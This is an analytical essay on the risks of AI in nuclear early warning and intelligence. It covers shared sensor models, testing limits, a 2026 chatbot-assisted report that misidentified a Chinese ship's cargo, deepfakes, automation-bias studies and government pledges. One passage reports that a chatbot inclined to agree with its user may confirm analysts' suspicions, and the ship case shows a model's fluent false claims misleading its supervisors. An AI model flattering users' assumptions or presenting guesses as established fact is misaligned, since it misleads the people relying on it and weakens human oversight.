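The calculation follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Confirmation from a second sensor multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by the chance that the sensor would confirm a real attack, divided by the chance that it would confirm a false alarm. In the example, confirmation from the independent radar multiplies the odds by 1,000, while confirmation from the shared model multiplies them by only ten.

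The crisis figures probably overstate how often a double alarm would be real, because crises tend to bring more military activity and therefore more false alarms. With 20 false alarms a year instead of two, a double alarm would be real about 83 per cent of the time with independent sensors and about 5 per cent with the shared model.

Reducing false alarms does not necessarily make up for the sensors' lost independence. If the shared model also removed 80 per cent of the satellites' false alarms, as the Space Force's program did with false tracks, the country would still have 20 times as many false double alarms as it had with independent sensors. The model would have to cut the satellites' false alarms a hundredfold to bring false double alarms back to their earlier rate.

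The rarity of real attacks can also make a model's confidence scores misleading. Suppose engineers train a model on equal numbers of real attacks and false alarms, and in that mixture 99 per cent of the alarms it scores at 99 per cent are real. If false alarms outnumber real attacks by 2,000 to one in practice, an alarm with that score has less than a 5 per cent chance of being real.

There is no public figure for how often a real model would fool both sensors, and one in ten could be far too high. Even existing sensors are never fully independent, since the same people and computers may handle both. Richter and Tom acknowledge that combining sensor data reduces the effect of noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails. But they worry that officers short of time may accept a single combined verdict in place of two separate reports.

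They suggest that using a separate algorithm for each type of sensor would be a sign that China wants to preserve the two-sensor check. The Defense Innovation Unit likewise requires its software to show where the data behind each alert came from. These precautions are sensible, but two algorithms trained on the same simulated attacks could still make the same mistake. To be properly independent, they would also need different training data.

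### The case for using AI

Older software and human crews make mistakes too, and the people who want more AI in warning systems have a good argument. The new satellites will produce far more data than crews could check by hand, so the choice is largely between kinds of automation. Cutting false tracks by 80 per cent would still leave about 240 for every real event, but crews would have much more time to examine each one.

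AI could also detect faults. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests using it to compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and to look for unusual sensor readings that indicate broken equipment. A program that looks for unusual readings might have caught the 1980 failure sooner, if engineers had set it up to compare the sensor data with what the command posts were receiving. Agahi is more cautious about asking AI whether a launch is a threat, because the answer depends on politics as well as physics.

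Better detection of real attacks could make false warnings less dangerous, because a government that expects to miss an attack has more reason to act on ambiguous evidence or to spread launch authority more widely. The Pentagon wants its new satellites partly because current ones have trouble detecting and tracking hypersonic weapons, which are very fast and can manoeuvre. Better detection could also help to correct a mistake, for instance by showing sooner that a rocket like the Norwegian one in 1995 is heading away.

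Whether AI will give leaders more time to think is harder to assess. Faster analysis might save a minute or so, which matters if a president has only ten. But much of the delay comes from waiting for a missile to rise above a radar's horizon and from getting people into a conference, and better software can do little to shorten either. Participants in the 2025 workshop also worried that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions. They knew of no American method for comparing AI with other ways of gaining time, such as changing doctrine so that a president has less need to decide before impact.

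A skilled person can sometimes outperform automation. The Space Force reported in DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission* that one operator beat an automated missile-reporting task on speed and accuracy every time. This is a publicity article about one person, so it proves little about operators in general.

The argument for using AI is strongest in distinguishing ordinary launches from other sources of heat, where engineers have plenty of real data and soon learn whether the program was right. It is much weaker for deciding whether an attack has begun.

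### What tests could establish

Engineers can learn a lot about such a system by testing it before they rely on it. They can replay recordings of old launches and false alarms, feed in faulty data, have specialists try to deceive it, and run it alongside the existing system without letting it issue warnings. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, because a program that works well by itself may still perform badly when people use it.

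Even an impressive result may leave a lot of uncertainty. If the Space Force's 100,000 tracks contained one real event for every 1,200 false ones, only about 83 were real. A program that missed 3.5 per cent of real missiles would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 83 without a miss. (The trial may have used many more real tracks than that, which would make the result more reassuring.)

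False reports of a nuclear attack are hard to rule out by testing, because an acceptable rate would be extremely low. As a rule of thumb, being 95 per cent confident that something happens less than once in *N* years takes about 3*N* years without it happening. Showing that a system produces a convincing false attack less than once in a thousand years would therefore take about 3,000 years without one. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) suggests that governments could aim to keep the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year, which by the same rule would take about 30 million years to confirm by observation.

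Saltini and Pan propose estimating the risk step by step, as regulators do for nuclear power stations. An analyst would start with an error, such as a model reporting a missile that does not exist, and estimate the chance that each later safeguard fails to stop it. If automatic checks miss one such error in 100 and operators miss one in 100 of those that remain, one in 10,000 gets through. The method is useful for comparing designs and finding weak points, but the estimate depends on the accuracy of the figures for each step. If whatever causes the automatic checks to miss the error also produces a display that convinces the operators, the true figure could be close to one in 100. Saltini and Pan accept that the method is limited in dealing with human behaviour, and that governments may be unable to estimate the risk with confidence.

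Updates weaken the evidence further. When FORGE entered service, SciTec promised four more major deliveries within two years and continuous improvements to the working system. Those updates may fix known errors, but each could also introduce new ones, so years of safe operation with one version are only partial evidence that the next will be safe.

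## False intelligence written by AI and fabricated evidence

A government can receive false evidence of a threat even when every sensor is working. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly identified its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four unnamed sources.

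This false report is probably the clearest public case of AI-written intelligence bringing two nuclear-armed states close to a confrontation. It was not a missile alarm, and there is no sign that anyone considered using nuclear weapons.

### The Chinese ship

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command, whose Pacific headquarters in Hawaii had supplied intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list). According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst entered this intelligence into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

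All four sources said the military began preparing to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Aircraft were reportedly already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

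It is unclear why officials looked again. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, they went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. According to Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, they were seeking further corroboration and found the error only minutes before the operation. Other accounts of CNN's story contain neither detail.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Which kind it was may not matter much, since a former senior official described the government's own tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The ship's name and the exact date are not public. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has disclosed what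 checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced the error.

Many accounts call the error a hallucination, a fluent but false statement produced by a language model. They may be right, but the chatbot could also have misjudged something that really was on the manifest. Vacuum pumps and high-strength steel, for example, have both ordinary industrial and nuclear uses.

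The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Later that day a defense official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department was committed to rigorously verifying intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans, according to Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026). China had not yet commented. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to let their internal watchdogs, the inspectors general, investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the senators relied on public reports and did not confirm the incident themselves. It is unclear whether any inspector general has opened an inquiry.

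The outline of the story is credible, since four people described it and the Pentagon did not deny it. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is weaker because it is one source's judgement. In a comparable case in 1993, the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, but inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port, though how much more is a guess.

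Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, China would have had to respond with force, the fighting would have had to spread, and one side would have had to use nuclear weapons on an enormous scale. No public information indicates how likely any of these steps was. Biddle also stresses, with better support, that the chatbot misled people who were directly supervising it. Toyo Keizai offers the more reassuring interpretation that human control worked because officials checked the intelligence before acting. But they checked it only after the analyst and the people who began planning the operation had missed the error. A check that late can stop a boarding party, but there may be no time for one when missiles appear to be on their way.

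### How a chatbot's answer becomes intelligence

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can give a specific, confident answer even when the evidence doesn't support one. The wording may look the same whether the model took a claim from a document or guessed it. Someone using the chatbot can ask where a claim came from, but a commander who receives the finished report usually cannot see that conversation.

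Readers who see a report in the standard intelligence format normally assume that an analyst has weighed the sources, separated facts from inferences and judged how confident to be, and that somebody else has reviewed the result. AI can produce the same format without that work having been done. Readers could once recognize a careless analyst by poor writing and missing details, but a chatbot removes those signs too.

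The report then gains authority as people act on it. A planner who receives it may assume that the analyst checked the cargo, and an officer who learns that aircraft are in the air may assume that the planner did. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but none of these people has added evidence about the ship, so the case for boarding is no stronger than when the chatbot first answered.

AI has sped up drafting much more than checking, which makes the problem worse. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes analysts who receive possible connections from a machine in seconds but may wait hours or days for other agencies to comment or for someone to validate the sources. The delay creates a temptation to skip these steps. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, officials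 told CNN that the technology was putting analysts under pressure to publish faster, and one source said that hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias, which the next section covers. Officials also said that the government has no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

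The number of users also matters. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defense personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of these probably concerned routine office work. But suppose, for illustration, that users entered 30 million prompts and one in a million put a serious error into a report that others relied on. That would produce 30 such reports. The real error rate is unknown.

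In April 2026, Michael Ellis, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), disclosed that the agency had used AI to create an intelligence report without human involvement for the first time, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what these systems produce.

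The senators want standards strong enough to keep AI-generated errors out of every circulated report. No agency could meet that standard, just as none has eliminated human error. A more realistic rule would forbid using force against a nuclear-armed state on the basis of an AI-assisted report until someone other than its author has checked the original evidence. In the ship's case, that would have meant reading the manifest and the intercepts without the chatbot's interpretation. This would have taken time, but cargo ships move slowly enough to allow it.

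A correct check helps little if the result does not reach the people who need it. The senators' letter also cites an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not exchange information properly, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That looks like a failure to use up-to-date information, and there is no public evidence that a hallucination caused it. The same weakness could keep a false report in use after an agency withdraws it. If copies remain in other databases, an AI search may find one months later and present it as evidence.

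### When several agencies make the same mistake

Intelligence agencies try to guard against a bad report by looking for a second source, but this fails if both sources depend on the same error. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA received several reports that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger. The reports seemed to confirm one another, but they were based on the same set of forged documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency exposed the forgery less than two weeks before the invasion.

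AI could make this kind of false agreement more common. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an essay that calls the result "synthetic consensus" and predicts that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the armed services will rely on the same underlying models, built from overlapping data. Suppose analysts at three agencies each ask a chatbot about the same manifest, and all three get the answer that the cargo is nuclear. The president hears that three agencies agree. If they used the same model, he may have little more evidence than if one analyst had asked three times. The same problem arises when two sensors share a model, but it is harder to notice here because the agencies have different names, staff and buildings.

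Using a different company's model as a check would help less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. The tests used ordinary questions, not intelligence problems, so the figure may not carry over. But it is a good reason not to treat agreement between two chatbots as independent confirmation. A photograph of the crates, or a source at the port where dockers loaded them, would be much better evidence.

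The wording of a question can also produce false agreement. Analysts who already suspect a ship may ask whether its cargo could be useful for a bomb, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may say that it could. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

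Combining experts' estimates into a single number can hide how much they disagree. In 2011 Barack Obama's advisers put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from about 40 to 95 per cent. The essay that HeadTopics summarises describes a hypothetical AI system that merges their views into a probability of 63.7 per cent. From that figure alone, Obama would not have known which evidence each adviser believed or why. Averaging can still be useful, because the average of many forecasts is often more accurate than a typical forecaster, but it works best when the forecasters make different mistakes. A president could also see both the average and the disagreement.

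The essay proposes designing AI to challenge decision-makers by generating the strongest competing explanation, separating facts from inferences and making uncertainty visible. A chatbot with those instructions might have listed the innocent uses of whatever the Chinese ship was carrying. But it could also have made the same mistake as the first chatbot, so this approach would be useful in addition to checking the evidence but a poor substitute for it.

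### Deepfakes in a nuclear crisis

The analyst in the ship case was presumably trying to get the right answer, but an enemy, a terrorist group or a hoaxer might fabricate evidence. Deepfakes are realistic video, audio or images fabricated or altered with AI. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the danger they pose in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, December 2025).

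The United States has promised to keep a person, not a machine, in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that person could still act on false information. In Dumbacher's most extreme scenario, a deepfake convinces a leader that a nuclear first strike is under way. She also worries that an AI-supported intelligence platform could raise a false alarm about an enemy mobilising its forces or about an attack with a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. She wants humans to keep control of early-warning systems in the United States and other nuclear states until engineers can prevent such errors.

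The wartime deepfakes she cites had less effect than their makers presumably wanted. In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers placed a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website that appeared to show the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to lay down their arms. The fake was clumsy, and the head did not quite fit the body. Ukraine's government had warned the public two weeks earlier to expect something like it, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video denying it. No unit is known to have surrendered because of it. In June 2023, hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on Russian stations near the Ukrainian border, announcing a full mobilisation. Some listeners believed it, but the Kremlin denied it the same day.

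In May 2025, while India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, were exchanging air and missile strikes, a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Hundreds of thousands of people watched it, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine. It does not appear to have changed what either government did.

These cases are somewhat encouraging, because the supposed speaker could deny the fake within hours and the governments concerned had their own ways of knowing what their forces were doing. But the makers of these videos were mostly trying to deceive the public. A forgery made for one head of state, when nobody could reach the person it imitated, would be harder to expose. If such an attempt had succeeded, the victim would have good reasons to keep it secret.

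### Would a leader believe it?

The natural objection to Dumbacher is that presidents learn of a nuclear attack from satellites and radars over secure lines, not from social media, and a video cannot create a missile track. This objection is strong against her most extreme scenario. A president who saw a convincing video of missiles leaving their silos would ask whether the sensors had detected a launch, and officers could tell him within a minute or two that the sensors had detected nothing.

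The objection is weaker for other kinds of false evidence. Satellites cannot immediately show whether an intercepted order to prepare nuclear weapons is genuine, or whether a foreign leader made a threat in private. Secure channels also carry information from public sources. The Cipher Brief describes a CIA system that uses language models to summarise large amounts of open-source material, which a former head of the agency's open-source work has called the intelligence "of first resort". Such a system could reduce a fabricated video to a sentence in a classified summary, removing the odd lighting or unnatural voice that might have exposed it.

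Leaders also talk to people outside these channels. In November 2008, while gunmen were still fighting in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with war. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert before American diplomats established that the minister had not made the call. Pakistani officials insisted that the caller's number belonged to the Indian foreign ministry. The hoaxer did this without AI. In 2025 somebody used an AI imitation of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to contact three foreign ministers. American officials called the attempt unsophisticated and unsuccessful, but voice cloning is now cheap enough for many people to try.

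Fabricated evidence may be most dangerous when it coincides with a sensor error. Officers in past false alarms asked whether an attack made sense at that moment, and a forgery could change the answer. In the previous section's invented example, an alarm confirmed by two independent sensors had about a one in three chance of being real. If a forged threat persuaded a president that an attack was 100 times more likely than the example assumed, he would put the chance that the alarm was real at about 98 per cent. The true chance would still be one in three, because the forgery would have changed only his expectations.

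### True warnings that people take for fakes

Governments that respond by distrusting anything AI might have fabricated could end up dismissing genuine evidence. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when the public knows about deepfakes, because they can then dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Honest people can also reject genuine evidence. Twomey and colleagues (2023) studied tweets about deepfakes during the war in Ukraine and found many people dismissing real footage as fake. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo looked stiff in a New Year's video at the end of 2018, after months of illness, and some opponents called it a deepfake. Soldiers who attempted a coup a week later cited the address as a reason to doubt that he could govern. Later analysis found no evidence that the video had been manipulated.

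In a nuclear crisis, the harm from rejecting a true message would depend on what the message said. Dismissing a report of a real attack could lead to deaths because people would not take shelter and forces would not disperse, but a country with submarines at sea could still retaliate. Dismissing a genuine reassurance could be worse, because a government that had fired a missile by accident or lost control of a unit would urgently need its enemy to believe its explanation.

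During the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev had his agreement to withdraw the missiles read on Radio Moscow because the usual diplomatic channels were slow. John F. Kennedy replied to the broadcast before the official text had reached him. A president today might reasonably wait for proof that such a broadcast was real. The hotline for written messages that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 would make it easier to check, but only if both sides used it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

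## Why human checks fail, and what governments have promised

Governments usually respond to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before a system carries it out. This rules out a machine that launches missiles on its own. It offers less protection against a false warning, because a person can approve an action without being able to tell that the reason for it is wrong. For example, people approved every step towards boarding the Chinese ship.

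### What a useful check requires

People checking a missile warning have very little time, and they may also stop paying attention. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a medical machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Its operators pressed a key to continue, dozens or even hundreds of times a day, until it became a habit. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. Missile-warning crews could easily form the same habit, because they get far more false alarms than real ones.

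The person also needs evidence that did not come from the machine, like the separate sensor data that officers had in 1979 and 1980. An officer who sees only the system's verdict and confidence score cannot tell whether the alarm is true.

People can oversee an automated system better if they know how it is likely to fail. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, discusses the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots could override the new flight-control software, but Boeing had not explained it to them properly. Long reliance on automation can also weaken the skills people need when it stops. In 2009, ice caused the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 to shut off over the Atlantic. The crew stalled the plane and failed to recognise the stall, although a computer was warning them about it among many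 other alerts.

People must also be free to disagree with a warning. An officer who calls an alarm false risks his career, and perhaps his country, while passing it up the chain is just following procedure. (Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for not filling in his logbook.) A government can truthfully say that a human approved a decision even if that person had no time, other evidence, training in the system's faults or real chance to object.

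### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The two main experiments on national security tasks measured only how people respond to advice, not how often they overlook problems when there is no alarm.

The larger one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten harder ones, with seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided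 at random whether the advice was right.

People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 per cent among people who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overrate their understanding. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often than those who got every round right, at more than 25 per cent of the time compared with 18 per cent.

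These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them, because switching was correct when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) addressed some of these problems in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. After adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences, they estimated that when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent.

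That is encouraging, although the study cannot show that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, by which time AI was much more familiar. They had also seen the aircraft for themselves, whereas a missile-warning officer sees only what the sensors and software report.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing (8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6 per cent). The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets trust systems for good reasons. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible, but the "extensively tested" advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others. Officers would presumably also trust a warning system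 more if it had passed years of tests, which would make its first convincing error harder to catch. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people rely too much on automation more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Neither experiment used a language model, which can defend a wrong answer in fluent prose. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such answers on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for doctors who received sound recommendations. The sample was small, and medicine is very different from missile warning. Still, the doctors were working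 in their own field and were free to ignore the advice.

People also reject correct information from machines, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In a nuclear crisis, officers already convinced that an attack was coming might likewise dismiss sensor readings that showed no attack.

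Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The paper counts 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total number of easy rounds in which they received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to switch. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident, without distrusting the AI.

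Even so, the study found no sign that the cadets were better at accepting correct advice, only at resisting wrong advice. Training officers to be suspicious of AI may not be enough to teach them to recognize when its advice is right.

### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot (Bertuccelli, 2004, *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*). In automatic mode, Patriot could identify a target and fire at it unless an operator stopped it.

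The crews were looking for very few missiles among many aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first thirty days. A system that mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have produced 41 false targets. Brookings judges that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss of the Tornado, though other safeguards might have prevented it.

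A Patriot shot down the F/A-18 despite a new safeguard. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Patriot and similar systems. After the Tornado's loss, he writes, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge told crews to bring their launchers to ready. The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

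Automation was a major cause of both shootdowns, but the Army had encouraged crews to depend on it. CSET notes that official guidance made automatic mode the default and that critics blamed training built on rote drills. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed a target the system had misidentified. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

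### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Automation was less to blame in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed a plane length or two behind the other. Yemen's Houthi forces had been attacking the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

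The ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was out of action, and that the Navy later found a related software fault across its fleet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the crew had labelled the two jets "unknown".

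The captain, not a computer, decided to fire, and investigators concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, which could be half the time the president has to decide during a missile warning.

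### Minab, 2026

AI's role is less clear in the American strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children, and that the likely cause was outdated data in the targeting system. This explanation fits the finding that the military had missed an analyst's note.

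The United States was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. It is not publicly known whether Maven's AI recommended the school or passed on an old entry from a target list. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed the software to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The change suggests a weakness in how Maven handled old information, but it does not show that AI chose the target.

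The pace of the campaign may have mattered more than any one program. American forces hit about 1,000 targets that day, or one every minute and a half. Planners had probably chosen many of them in advance, so this rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each. But Kahn and colleagues note that one Army unit using Maven needed only twenty people to match the work of a targeting cell that had more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff has fewer people who might notice an outdated entry.

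Accounts of Lavender, an Israeli program that identified suspected Hamas members in Gaza, differ on whether its users really checked its output. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that users often acted as a "rubber stamp", although the program was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, teaching operators about automation bias would not have solved the problem, because their commanders had already accepted the errors.

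### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, in which they promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review has similar wording.

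According to *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025), the United States, France, Britain and China have promised to keep the final decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Officials from Russia, India and Pakistan have made looser statements in favour of human control. North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, have made no comparable promise.

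In the defense authorisation act it passed in December 2024, the US Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. This statement is weaker than a ban with penalties, and it concerns carrying out orders more than the warnings that lead to them.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly also backed a general resolution on military AI by a large majority, with only Russia and North Korea against. A year later more than 100 states supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which called for human control and oversight of those systems. The United States and Russia were among the few states that voted against it. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments.

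These promises have some value. An automated launch system would be extremely dangerous, and a government that has publicly rejected one would suffer politically for building it. But no outsider can inspect the software to check that a government has kept its promise, and the promises would do little about a false warning. AI could misread the sensors, overstate the number of missiles and recommend a response, and a president who then gave the order would still have complied with the Biden–Xi statement. Russia's Perimeter system seems to comply too, because a few officers in a bunker make the final decision. Shanahan welcomes the statement but thinks it distracts from the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

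The American, British and French wording is better because "informing" covers warnings and intelligence. But a government could still claim to comply by having an operator glance at an AI-generated alert and forward it.

An early draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included almost the same nuclear clause as the Biden–Xi statement, but Shanahan points out that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the US-led declaration by October 2024. It says states should train their personnel to reduce automation bias, a measure the Biden–Xi statement leaves out.

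### Which safeguards would help

Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports planning for nuclear use. This would take little effort and would show readers where to be careful, but the experiments give reason to doubt that they would be. West Point cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI as after advice from a human analyst. In the nine-country survey, people were more willing to follow an AI than a human when the adviser was still in testing. If most reports involve AI, the label will also soon appear on nearly everything. A more useful label would identify which statements came from a model and show whether anybody had checked them against the original evidence.

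Risk assessment before deployment could catch more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists and sets out options, including a special testing regime for AI in nuclear systems. The tests would cover both the software's reliability and how well people and AI perform together. Examiners could, for example, give crews realistic false alarms during exercises and count how many they reject, which would measure automation bias directly. They would have to keep the exercise data away from live displays, which NORAD failed to do in 1979. The Federation also suggests setting up a system for reporting incidents, starting with less risky uses such as maintenance, and guarding against the gradual spread of AI into more sensitive decisions.

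A fail-safe review looks at the whole nuclear enterprise instead of one program. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, describes it in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States did one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The organisation wants every nuclear state to conduct a review that takes account of AI, because older reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

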